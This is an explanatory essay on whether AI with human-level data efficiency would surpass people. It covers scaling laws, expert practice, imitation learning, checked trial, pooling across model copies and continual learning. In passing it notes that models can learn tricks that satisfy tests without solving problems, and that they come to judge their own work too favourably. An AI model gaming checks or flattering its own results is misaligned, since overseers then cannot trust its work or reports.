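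The genome could contain instructions for building a brain that learns well. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which define what a learner tries to improve, while the equivalent of training the weights happens within a lifetime. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also gives some of the credit to innate drives such as hunger and curiosity, and notes that they took hundreds of millions of years of selection to produce, with each animal's life serving as one trial. The genome's small size limits how many facts people can inherit, but it doesn't limit how much learning their inheritance can save them. For example, an instinct to attend to faces might take few genes to encode and still make years of later experience more informative.

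This affects the head start from the previous section, in which a person inherited the equivalent of 20 trillion tokens. The genome couldn't hold that much knowledge, but it could hold a better way of learning. That would make all later data more valuable, which is the kind of efficiency the supply version requires. This isn't decisive, because a compact inheritance could also help a great deal in infancy and very little afterwards.

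### Familiar objects

People also bring a lifetime of learning to each new task. Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much this helps in the video game experiment mentioned earlier. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, they removed familiar cues one kind at a time:

- They replaced recognizable objects with plain blocks.
- They added distracting blocks, so that the real objects no longer stood out.
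- They filled the background with textures that hid which surfaces and ladders a player could use.
- They gave things that worked alike different appearances.
- They turned the whole game on its side, so that gravity no longer pointed down the screen.

Each change on its own slowed people down. The steep slowdown reported earlier came when Dubey and colleagues masked the main cues about objects all at once, and players then explored almost at random. The team also tested a learning program on a smaller version of the game. Removing the meanings of objects hardly affected the program, because it started with no information about them, but it slowed down when similar things no longer looked alike.

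In this game, knowledge of objects makes people at least ten times as fast. That is a large effect from a few cues, but far short of a factor of 100,000. Even in the hardest version, people had their eyesight, their sense of space and their expectation that objects persist, so the experiment gives only a lower bound on what priors contribute. It doesn't show how much of this knowledge is innate and how much is learned in childhood.

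### Predicting the next word

All these comparisons also depend on the test. According to a footnote in the same essay, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token by 2022. On that test, machines are the more efficient learners, and the ratio of data has no finite value because a person doesn't reach the model's score after any number of words.

Hardly anyone regards this as the right test of intelligence, since people don't spend their childhood practising it. But the usual alternatives favour people, because researchers choose tasks that people do well, such as holding a conversation, and then count all the data a model used to learn a different task. Frank (2023) adds that children are given simple tests and a lot of help, while models are given complex reasoning problems. He expects a gap to remain even under matched tests, because adults pass most of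 the tests given to models despite having encountered far less language.

### Learning one more skill

Evolution, childhood and the senses might explain why a model needs so much data to get started, but Patel argues that they can't explain why it needs so much afterwards. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. But AI companies pay hundreds of experts or more to produce worked examples and marking schemes for each skill they want a model to have, even for simple tasks like tidying up a Word document. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training tries it hundreds or thousands of times.

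Patel's explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. If the model never finds a correct solution, there is nothing to reward, so experts must first show it enough examples to make success possible. But some of this work is needed because a commercial model has to handle the requests of millions of customers. A human trainee who had to prepare for all of them would need more lessons too.

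Models learn new things much faster within a session than during training. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives two cases: a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, and it can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once. The same model can therefore be close to human efficiency when it learns from its input and far below it when it learns through changes to its weights. Defenders of machines tend to cite learning from input, while critics tend to cite training.

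### Learning to drive

Driving is the most popular example of the gap, but its size depends heavily on what counts as a teenager's data. Patel counts 20 hours of practice, but a sixteen-year-old has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours. The LessWrong essay puts Waymo's driverless cars at about 200 million miles and Tesla's supervised system at 10 billion. Those distances equal about 7 million and 330 million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour.

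| | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

Patel says machines need at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's whole life as training. Tesla's total fits that claim, but Waymo's road miles do not. Neither total is an accurate measure of training data, because a company needn't train on every mile its cars drive, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

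The essay said that Byrnes saw the driving gap as evidence that much better algorithms have yet to be found. It countered that people don't learn to drive in 30 hours, because they have already been learning for nearly two decades. Byrnes replied that he had never made that argument and agreed that the comparison was unfair. He argued instead that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, add 30 hours of driving, and get a driver as good as a person. If such an algorithm existed, he said, someone would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He concluded that the brain can do something that no existing algorithm can, even with the same data.

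Byrnes expected and rejected two objections, that the resulting system would be too large for a car's computer and that training it would cost too much. The essayist apologized for the misreading and said the line about thirty hours was aimed at a more naive argument, but defended the first objection, arguing that a car's computer can hold only a small model, which needs more data to make up for its size. EfficientZero V2 is a program that learns games by planning inside its own model of them. The essayist gave a 60% chance that a much larger version could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. The essayist conceded that a few ideas are still missing, especially about how to train a good world model (a learned simulator), and expected them to require more computing power.

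Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times a teenager's driving practice but only a fifth of their waking life so far. If the essayist is right, the machine would be far less efficient than a person by the marginal count (driving practice only) but more efficient by the total count (all waking hours). The total count overstates the machine's advantage, because the teenager used those years to learn much more than driving.

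They also disagreed about how to count practice that takes place inside the learner. The essay credits EfficientZero V2 with learning games from two hours of play, but the program gets much more training from those hours by replaying them and simulating further play. Byrnes compared this with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself 40 million times. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head", he would still consider the 40 million important. A person who replays a memory isn't paying attention to the world, so replay takes time away from new experience. Byrnes considered these techniques useful when data is scarce but largely irrelevant to a comparison with people. Another commenter asked whether people might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes didn't find this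 plausible.

Byrnes doesn't believe the rival explanation that brains are efficient because they resemble enormous language models, though he accepts that it is coherent. This is partly because brains keep learning throughout life and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. The essayist thinks familiar methods can close most of the remaining gap.

Nobody has built the general learner that Byrnes describes, and neither he nor the essayist disputes this. It is harder to say why. Byrnes infers that someone would have built it if they knew how, which is reasonable if it needs only modest computing power, as he believes. If it needs an enormous amount, as the essayist believes, the absence of such a system is weaker evidence of a missing algorithm.

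### What "human-level" would mean

The measure of efficiency also fixes how much more data the machine has than a person, and the argument depends on that multiple.

| Measure | What a machine with human-level efficiency could do | Machine's data relative to a person's |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Learn language and general knowledge from about 200 million tokens | 50,000 to 1 million times |
| Visual information | Learn as much from each bit as a child does by age 12 | About a fifteenth |
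| Examples of one skill | Learn a trade from the lessons an educated adult needs | Different in every field |
| Whole life | Gain a person's full range of abilities from a person's experience | Depends on recordings and simulators |

The argument is strongest when data is counted in words, because by that measure the machine has the huge surplus assumed in the previous section.

Counting visual information reverses the result. If a machine has a fifteenth of a child's data, it must become fifteen times as efficient as the child to match the child's effective experience. The ordering version then fails, because the machine reaches human efficiency before that point. The supply version also fails, unless developers add enough video or simulated experience to give the machine more data than the child.

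Machines already predict the next word better than people do, but this hasn't made them superhuman at everything people do with language.

If a machine needed only as many examples as a person to learn a skill, that would mainly suggest superhuman breadth. A machine that could learn any trade from an ordinary course of lessons could learn them all. To surpass the best practitioner of one trade, it would need more good examples than that person has had, and in some trades they don't exist.

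Byrnes's comparison uses the strictest standard, because the machine must match a person's whole range of abilities after learning from one human lifetime of data. A machine that met this standard would have no hidden weakness in a kind of learning left untested. Developers could then train it on two lifetimes of experience, or a thousand, but only if they could record or simulate the extra experience.

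## What more data does for a learner

Even if developers could supply that extra experience, the supply version still requires ability to keep rising as experience grows far beyond what any person has had. The scaling law estimates how fast the returns diminish for machines. People with unusually long or short careers give some idea of how experience affects a learner that already has human efficiency.

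### Diminishing returns

In the scaling law, the error due to limited data is B/D^b, so multiplying the data by k divides this error by k^b. Hoffmann and colleagues put b at about 0.28. With that exponent, 1,000 times as much data divides this error by about 7, and 100,000 times as much divides it by about 25. The later fits have higher exponents, so they predict larger reductions.

| Exponent b | 10 times the data | 1,000 times | 100,000 times |
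|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 1.9-fold | 7-fold | 25-fold |
| 0.366 (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 2.3-fold | 13-fold | 68-fold |
| 0.435 (Qin and colleagues) | 2.7-fold | 20-fold | 150-fold |

These reductions apply only to the data term. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, and a model so large that its size doesn't matter, the total loss is 3.46 after 200 million tokens and 1.76 after 20 trillion. More data can't bring the loss below 1.69, so an ordinary learner with 100,000 times a person's data has removed almost all the error that data can remove.

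That leaves little for an efficient learner to gain. If one reached a loss of 1.76 after only 200 million tokens and had the same exponent, 100,000 times as much data would lower its loss by another 0.06. The same proportional increase lowered the ordinary learner's loss by 1.7.

Even a drop of 0.06 could reflect large gains in ability, because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult skill, and a model's probability for the correct token rises from 1% to 90% on those tokens. Its average loss falls by only 0.0045. A drop of 0.06 could therefore reflect a dozen such advances or just slightly better guesses about people's names and choice of synonyms, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

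The value of fewer errors also depends on the task. If a worker's error rate falls 7-fold, from 1% to 0.14% per step, their chance of finishing a hundred-step job without a mistake rises from 37% to 87%. At noughts and crosses, the same improvement would not help a competent adult, who already never loses. So the calculation supports the premise that more data keeps helping, but we can't tell from it how much ability the machine gains.

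### Repeated and redundant data

The formula also assumes that every token is new. If a collection repeats everything ten times and the learner gains nothing from the repeats, 100,000 times as much data is equivalent to 10,000 times as much, and the 25-fold reduction becomes 13-fold.

A model does learn something from repeated text. But even with unlimited compute, Kim and colleagues' methods for reusing text gave the same benefit as about five times as much data, far less than 100,000 times.

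Different texts that explain the same thing are more useful than exact copies, at least to current models. Forethought points out that models learn about the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it in different ways, not from the paper that introduced it. A learner with human efficiency might understand the design after the paper and a few tutorials, and would learn very little from the remaining millions. Redundancy therefore reduces the value of the surplus most for an efficient learner, the kind in the supply version.

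### Practice and skill in people

People are the only known learners with general human-level data efficiency, so critics of the supply version can ask how much extra experience helps people. If experience were enough, the most practised people should be far ahead of everyone else.

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson came close to this view. In 1993 he and two colleagues argued that deliberate practice, meaning activities designed to improve performance, largely accounts for differences between experts. The best musicians in their studies had practised alone for an average of about 10,000 hours by early adulthood, thousands of hours more than the less accomplished groups. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) review the many tests of this claim in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* Their earlier analysis of 88 studies found that practice explained 14% of the variance in performance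 between people overall, and 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions.

Ericsson objected that many of these studies had measured the wrong kind of practice. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, a reply to the critics, cites an analysis with stricter criteria in which practice explained over 50% of the variance after a correction for measurement error. It adds that two of the critics had co-written a study that found a similar share for peak chess ratings. According to Hambrick and colleagues, that analysis arrived at 61% by assuming in its correction that people report their past practice rather unreliably, and the figure falls to 46% under an assumption closer to Ericsson's own earlier statements. The original violin study may also have been unusually favourable. *The role of deliberate practice in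 expert performance* puts its correlation between practice and skill at 0.70, compared with an average of 0.48 across studies of music.

Even the higher estimates leave large differences between people with the same amount of practice. Masters at a chess club in Buenos Aires reported practicing for between 3,016 and 23,608 hours before reaching that level. *Checkmate to deliberate practice* notes that when Magnus Carlsen was world champion, the ten players ranked just below him had been playing seriously for at least 6.6 years longer than he had, on average.

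Among the very best performers, more practice in one's own field goes with slightly worse results. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) combines data on more than 34,000 leading athletes, scientists, musicians and chess players. World-class athletes had practised their main sport less than athletes who reached only national class, and had spent more time on other sports. Chess players who reached the world's top three peaked 48 rating points above those who reached only fourth to tenth place, despite being rated 62 points lower at age 14. The chess comparison covers just 24 players, but Nobel laureates also started more slowly than nominees who never won.

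This doesn't mean practice is harmful. Güllich and colleagues stress that many world-class performers practised a great deal, and among young athletes the relationship is reversed, and those who practise their sport more do better. Most people in these comparisons already had years of training, and they differed in many ways besides how much they had trained.

The evidence also comes from comparisons between learners, which mostly show that some people learn faster than others. The supply version is about what happens when one learner gets more data, and that is the question that matters for machines. As Hambrick and colleagues explain, practice can improve everyone enormously and still account for little of the difference between them. In an experiment they describe, a student who could remember 7 random digits could remember 79 after more than 200 hours of training. If every student trained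 for the same time and improved that much, practice would explain none of the differences in their final scores.

In the simple model's terms, people differ in e as well as in D. Among the Buenos Aires masters, the slowest needed almost eight times as much practice as the fastest. "Human-level efficiency" is therefore ambiguous, and a machine that learns like a typical club player would need more data to make up for lacking Carlsen's talent. Among players who became masters, extra practice was enough to make up for slower learning, but the figures leave out anyone who practised for decades without becoming a master.

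More experience may not remove such differences. Hambrick and colleagues report on a study of 10,088 people in 31 military jobs. The correlation between general ability test scores and job performance fell from 0.34 to 0.21 in the first years and then stopped falling. If experience could fully replace ability, the correlation should have kept falling towards zero.

### Experience in medicine

Medicine is a harder test than chess because doctors work for decades and their patients' results matter. *Systematic review* (2005) covered 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge and quality of care changed with their age or years in practice. Performance fell on at least some measures in 45 of the evaluations and rose in only two.

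More recent research is less bleak. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covered 63 evaluations published after the earlier review's search ended. More experience was at least partly associated with better care in 43% of them, showed no association in 35% and was associated with worse care in 22%. The clearest benefit was in safety, especially in surgery. In *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (2026), Heybati, Jacox and colleagues found a similar division across 17 studies of more than seven million patients. Older surgeons' patients generally had lower mortality, although the results for deaths around the operation were inconsistent. In non-surgical care, which only three of the studies covered, younger doctors' patients were less likely to die.

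The number of cases a doctor has treated is a better measure of how much data they have learned from than their years of practice. *Association of mortality and physician experience in prehospital anaesthesia* followed doctors who were new to Finland's emergency helicopters and anaesthetized patients before they reached hospital. Within 30 days, 38% of the least experienced group's patients died, compared with 26% of the most experienced group's. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of death were still 41% lower for patients of the most experienced group.

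These results fit a learning curve that is steep at first and then nearly flat. The helicopter doctors were new to a difficult procedure and could quickly see whether it had worked. A family doctor in their thirtieth year of practice sees mostly familiar complaints and may never find out how a patient fared, so they may learn little from another thousand appointments.

### Why people level off

Defenders of the supply version can reply that people stop improving for reasons that don't apply to machines. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* lists several explanations for poorer performance among older doctors. Their memory or speed of thought may decline, they may forget what they learned at medical school, and medical standards may change after they qualify. Some also specialize and lose broader skills. These changes happen while doctors gain experience, so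 researchers usually can't separate their effects from those of experience.

Chess players eventually get worse with age, even though they keep gaining experience. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* reports an analysis of German players in which experts lost more rating points after their peak than weaker players did, roughly in proportion to how far they had risen, before their ratings stabilized in later years. A model's weights don't age, though its knowledge goes out of date unless developers keep training it.

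Time also limits how much people can practice. Hambrick and colleagues cite an estimate that people can sustain about four hours of deliberate practice a day. Fifty years at that rate comes to 73,000 hours, only about seven times the often-cited 10,000 hours. No one has had a thousand times as much practice as an ordinary expert, so we don't know what effect that would have.

The scaling law also predicts slow progress for such a learner. With an exponent of 0.28, doubling the data reduces the error by only 18%. A surgeon who improved at that rate would make 18% fewer errors after forty years than after twenty, and a slight decline in eyesight or memory could cancel the gain. To an observer, this would look like a plateau. On the same curve, a surgeon who didn't age and could perform 100,000 times as many operations would still reduce their errors 25-fold.

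But human learning may level off more quickly. *Playing off the curve* discusses the average progress of internationally rated chess players, who rose from about 2200 points to more than 2500. A player with a 300-point advantage should score about 85% of the points in a match. The players' progress looked more like an exponential curve than a power law, with each unit of practice closing about a fifth of the remaining distance to a ceiling. After twenty such units, only about 1% of the distance would be left, and more practice would barely help.

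If a machine learned along the same curve towards the same ceiling, the supply version would fail. But computers play chess far better than any person, so the ceiling can't be a property of the game. It more likely comes from the player's memory and speed of calculation, much like the size term in the scaling law. A bigger or faster machine would then have a higher ceiling, and would need both its size and its data to surpass people. This preserves the conclusion, but it adds an assumption about the machine's size or speed that human-level data efficiency alone doesn't provide.

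Ageing is also only a partial reply to the objection. Carlsen overtook older, more experienced players when many of them were still in their prime, so their age can't explain why he was better. Talent matters a great deal within the range of experience that people have, and we have no evidence from people about whether it would matter less with a thousand times as much experience.

### The human-quality ceiling

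Another objection is that language models learn mostly by imitating what people have written, so the extra data consists mostly of human-level work. A perfect imitator of ordinary doctors would make ordinary doctors' mistakes, however many case notes it had read.

Forethought calls the upper limit of such material the human-quality ceiling, meaning the best data that developers can easily get from human expertise or from things people have built. An expert's recorded demonstration of how to design an experiment is roughly at the ceiling, and so is a training task that requires an AI to rebuild a complex piece of real software. A good undergraduate's demonstration would be below it. Forethought admits the concept is vague, since an expert may be far better at some parts of a job than at others.

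Until now, developers have mostly improved their data by moving it closer to this ceiling. They filter out bad text, and they have increasingly replaced casual workers with qualified specialists. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training. These methods rely on skill that people already have or have shown in their work. Above the ceiling there is no such skill to draw on, so an AI has to create better examples than any it has seen, which takes more thought and computing.

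Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, for two reasons. An AI can spend much longer than usual on a problem and then train on the improved answer, so it can later produce work of that quality quickly. Researchers call repeated rounds of this process "iterated distillation and amplification". Developers can also set problems that are harder to solve than to check. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, ask for the factors, and check the answer without being able to factor the product themselves.

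Forethought also argues that the slowdown happens only once in a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If creating data above the ceiling makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates.

This works only if the handicap stays the same. If good examples become harder to create and check as the work becomes more advanced, the delay could be 50% for one improvement and 300% for the next, and progress might not accelerate at all. Forethought's best evidence that the problem is modest depends on whether progress has slowed in the many fields where data has already come close to the ceiling. If it hasn't, the effect is probably small. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the explosion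 take more than twice as long.

The dependence on human material creates another problem for the ordering version. Forethought expects AIs to match human researchers partly because people have written so much about today's methods. When the AIs invent new methods, they won't have a similar body of human writing to learn from, and they may fall below human researchers again in the field they have just changed. They could write the missing tutorials themselves, but this would take extra work, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax. If this is right, a machine that reached human level through the quantity of its data would be at that level only where data was plentiful, and might have to become more data-efficient to stay there.

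### Averaging out errors

Models can surpass the people they imitate. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with small language models that learned chess from records of online games. Each model trained only on games by players below a certain rating, learning to predict the next character in the record. The models were not given the rules or any information about which players were good.

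Their strength depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among likely moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts for a human player. Close to 0, it always plays the move with the highest predicted probability. At the low setting, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

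Suppose, for example, that in some position each player plays the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies also plays the best move 40% of the time. If the model instead always plays the most common move, it plays the best one every time. This works like a vote among the players it learned from, in which the best move wins because their mistakes are spread over different moves. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealized setting, a model that copies the frequencies exactly can never beat the best player it learned from.

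The experiment also reached the limit of voting. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 who does the same. The stronger players' games were also less varied. If most players share a misconception, voting makes the model's play worse, because a model that always plays the most common move will make their mistake every time. Zhang and colleagues warn that averaging out errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

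In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later tested the same effect with invented facts. Each simulated expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Every model in this test had 10 million samples, whether they came from a few experts or many, so the improvement came from having more independent experts, not more data. A thousand times as much text from people who shared the same errors wouldn't have helped.

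### Combining what different people know

Voting fails when most people are wrong about a subject, but a model can still do well if those who understand the subject write about it more. Abreu and colleagues divided their invented facts into 5,000 areas and gave each simulated expert knowledge of only some of them. Even when each expert knew just 1% of all the facts, a model trained on the writing of enough experts came close to perfect accuracy, as long as the experts wrote mainly about what they knew. The model did worse as they wrote more about other subjects.

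This is a small example of superhuman breadth. The model could answer far more questions than any one of its teachers, but every question was one that at least one teacher could have answered. More data of this kind does more to help a machine match experts across many fields than to surpass them in any one.

A model has to combine its teachers' knowledge to answer questions that none of them could answer alone. If one expert knows who composed a song and another knows where that composer was born, neither alone can say where the song's composer was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. It learned almost all the facts but scored only 34% on questions that required knowledge from two experts, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rewording the facts in more varied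 ways raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate answer raised it above 60%.

A machine can have all the data needed for a conclusion and still fail to draw it. Much of the value of broader data may depend on the machine spending time on reasoning, which a larger collection of text doesn't supply.

Experience in several fields could also make a learner better in its main one. Güllich and colleagues report that Nobel laureates had studied and worked in more disciplines than winners of national awards. They also cite an analysis of 911 operas, which found that an opera was more successful the more its composer had already written across all genres, and less successful the more operas the composer had already written in the same genre. One explanation they propose is that varied experience makes people better at learning in their main field.

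If that is true of machines, the earlier calculation for surgery was too pessimistic, because it assumed that the machine would learn nothing useful from other occupations. But the human evidence comes from people with unusual ability who chose two or three related pursuits, and it doesn't show that the benefit continues through thousands of occupations. Abreu and colleagues' study doesn't settle that question either, because it tests only combinations of existing knowledge and leaves out what they call skill discovery.

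### Learning by checked trial

A machine can also discover better methods through reinforcement learning, by trying things and checking the results. Suppose a model solves a difficult programming problem in only 1% of its attempts. In 500 attempts, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and tests can pick out the successes. Training on those successes lets the model move on to problems that were previously out of reach.

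People supply only the problem and a way to check answers, so nobody has to know the solution. The human-quality ceiling applies to demonstrations, not to this kind of training, and Forethought notes that experts already build training tasks that yield data above the ceiling. AlphaZero learned from games against itself and surpassed the strongest earlier chess programs. But Zhang and colleagues' models, which imitated human players, never got much beyond a rating of 1500, despite having access to about a billion human games.

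This is the clearest route from more data to superhuman depth, because the data can improve as the learner does. It still has limits. As Patel points out, a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. A faulty check is worse, because the model will learn whatever passes it, including tricks that satisfy the tests without solving the problem.

The check must also be quick and cheap enough to repeat thousands of times. A computer can test a program in seconds, but the results of a new school curriculum may take ten years to appear and depend on many other things. In work like curriculum design, a machine may have more human examples than anyone could read but very few attempts of its own that have been checked.

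## How machines get more data than people, and where they cannot

Developers can get more of those checked attempts by having a model do real jobs. A person can do a job for about forty years, and much of what they learned goes with them when they retire. Copies of a model can do the same job at the same time, and a developer can combine what the copies learn.

### Pooling experience across copies

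In pooling, many copies of a model work at the same time, and the developer records what each copy did and how it turned out. The developer discards records from which the model would learn nothing or learn the wrong thing, then trains a shared set of weights on the rest. Every copy receives the updated weights, including copies that never encountered the situations in the training data.

A copy of an AI system that runs day and night works 8,760 hours a year, about 4.4 times as long as a full-time employee. Even at human speed, ten thousand copies would accumulate about 44,000 working years of experience in one calendar year, or more than a thousand careers.

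In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel claimed that an AI that can learn on the job "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly" with no further algorithmic progress. Its copies would do different jobs and pool their lessons, so a single AI would in effect learn every job in the world. This is the supply version of the argument, with work experience in place of text. It most directly supports superhuman breadth. Superhuman depth depends on how much the thousandth copy in the same job adds to what the others have learned.

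Patel thought current models couldn't do this because they lacked continual learning. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from what the teacher wrote. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

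The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that users had barely tried the workarounds. They could fill the model's input with good examples of the work they want, give it tools and notes, train a small add-on to its weights, or retrain the whole model from time to time. He pointed out that employers spend years training people, and that hardly anyone had put that much effort into training an AI for one job. He expected models to solve the problem in ways that don't much resemble human learning.

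This is a good answer to the complaint that models are of limited use at work, but it does little to address the claim about superintelligence, because most of the workarounds don't pool what is learned from different customers. Examples in one customer's input help only that customer. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied directly to the claim about superintelligence. He found it reasonable, but warned that the change might not be rapid if efficient learning takes a lot of compute.

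### Duplicated experience

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel himself expected diminishing returns from adding more copies. He supposed that the first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot and the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that the others had missed.

How much the extra copies add depends on how often new situations come up. Suppose accountants meet one kind of problem every week and another once in a thousand working years. In a year, the ten thousand copies would meet the weekly problem about two million times, nearly all of them redundant, and the rare problem 44 times. A person has only a 4% chance of meeting the rare problem once in a 40-year career.

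So pooling mainly improves how a machine handles rare situations, which can matter a lot when there are many kinds of them. If accountancy has a thousand different problems that each come up once in a thousand years, an accountant meets one of them every year on average, usually for the first time. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site argues that many jobs are like this, and that in AI research even the billionth copy of an AI would see something important that the others hadn't.

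Another commenter pointed out that a group of copies of an AI can learn a job faster than a person even if each copy learns badly. If the group needs a thousand times as much data as a person but has ten thousand copies collecting it, it finishes in a tenth of the time. The commenter said this wouldn't work for war, because nobody can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand different wars.

Work that has to happen in sequence is another exception. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that more researchers help only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and usefully recombine the results. If each experiment depends on the last, most of the ten thousand copies are idle.

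### Records that customers won't share

A developer can train only on records it has permission to use. According to Forethought, the most successful sales pitch to companies at present is a promise never to train on their data. A company's records may be what distinguishes it from its competitors, and those competitors could end up using a model trained on those records.

Forethought suggests two ways an AI developer could get a company's data. The first is to pay more for the data than the company expected to earn from it, perhaps in the developer's own shares, because a model trained on it would create value across the whole economy. Owners might still refuse because they like running their business or hope for a better price. The second, which Forethought finds more convincing, is an exclusive deal in which the developer trains a separate model on the company's data and lets only that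 company use the model.

Exclusive deals would help machines do existing jobs but lose much of the benefit of pooling experience. Suppose the ten thousand copies work for 200 accountancy firms, 50 at each. A model that learns from only one firm gains about 220 working years of experience a year, still far more than any accountant. But it encounters a problem that arises once in a thousand working years only about every four and a half years, compared with 44 times a year if the firms share. Forethought accepts that this would slow learning. It also expects refusals to become rare in competitive industries once one firm has adopted AI and the others have to keep up.

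Even with permission to use records, a developer has to work out which ones are worth learning from. Greenblatt says one of the main weaknesses of current AIs is that they aren't good at judging whether they have done something well, especially once training rewards them for judging their work favourably. Customers' reactions are an unreliable substitute. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article from the news site Transformer, notes that if a model updated its weights after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist.

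### Forgetting

Training a neural network on something new can erase what it learned before, because the same weights store both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. People forget too, but gradually. One explanation is that the brain first stores new memories in the hippocampus, where they overlap little with older ones, while the cortex changes slowly.

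IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the remedies for forgetting into three families. Replay mixes old data, or imitations of it, into the new training. Regularization limits how far training can move the weights that matter most for earlier skills. Dynamic architectures add new weights for new skills. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that AI companies already use, trains a small set of extra weights while leaving the original model unchanged. It works for small changes, but Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which can't turn the book into a manual on an unrelated subject such as motorcycle repair.

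Continual learning methods already work in narrow settings. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used data from Bosch, where models had to predict maintenance needs for 25 product configurations introduced over five years. The machines produced too much sensor data to keep, so nobody could retrain the models on all of it. Continual learning lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary retraining on new data and a separate model for each configuration. But a new configuration of a familiar product is a much smaller change than a new profession.

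### Continual learning in late 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In late October, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described language models as largely static once deployed. It proposed giving them regular offline periods of "sleep". While in use, the model holds new information in fast, temporary components. During sleep, it takes no input, activates spare parameters and moves the new information into them to avoid overwriting the old. It then generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields and trains on the most useful ones.

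Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that when a model learned to translate into one new language after another, ordinary training made it forget the earlier languages, while the sleeping model lost almost nothing. The sleeping model also learned facts from documents better than a model trained the ordinary way. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), the paper behind the framework, stresses the importance of letting the number of active parameters grow. These are real advances against forgetting, but learning a series of languages is still far from combining a year of work by thousands of copies.

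Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, raised a similar objection to earlier work by the same group. He told Transformer that the work probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". In his view, a system that learns like a person has to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve. Current methods still depend on people to prepare the data.

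*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes a November experiment in which researchers at six US universities let a model edit its own 27 billion weights directly instead of training it. Its best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started again from the original weights, so the gains didn't build up from one session to the next, which they must do for pooling to work.

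Developers can get part of the benefit without solving any of this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, describes a transition in which a company gives its model further training on recent work every week, and eventually every day. With weekly training, a lesson that one copy learned would reach the others a week later. That is slower than a person correcting a mistake on the spot, but much faster than the decades it takes to train a new generation of workers.

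Sharing the result with every copy creates problems. A lesson about how one laboratory prepares its slides may be wrong in the next, and Patel stresses that such local knowledge makes up much of most jobs. He reports the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialized agents could keep their local skills and send what they learn to a central model. An IBM engineer points out that customers rely on models with fixed weights to behave the same way every day. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warns that safety tests may no longer be valid once a model has changed.

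### A thousand workers for four months

A developer that can't learn from copies of its AI can record people instead. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras. In 4 months, they would record about 333 years of work per job, which is more than eight 40-year careers.

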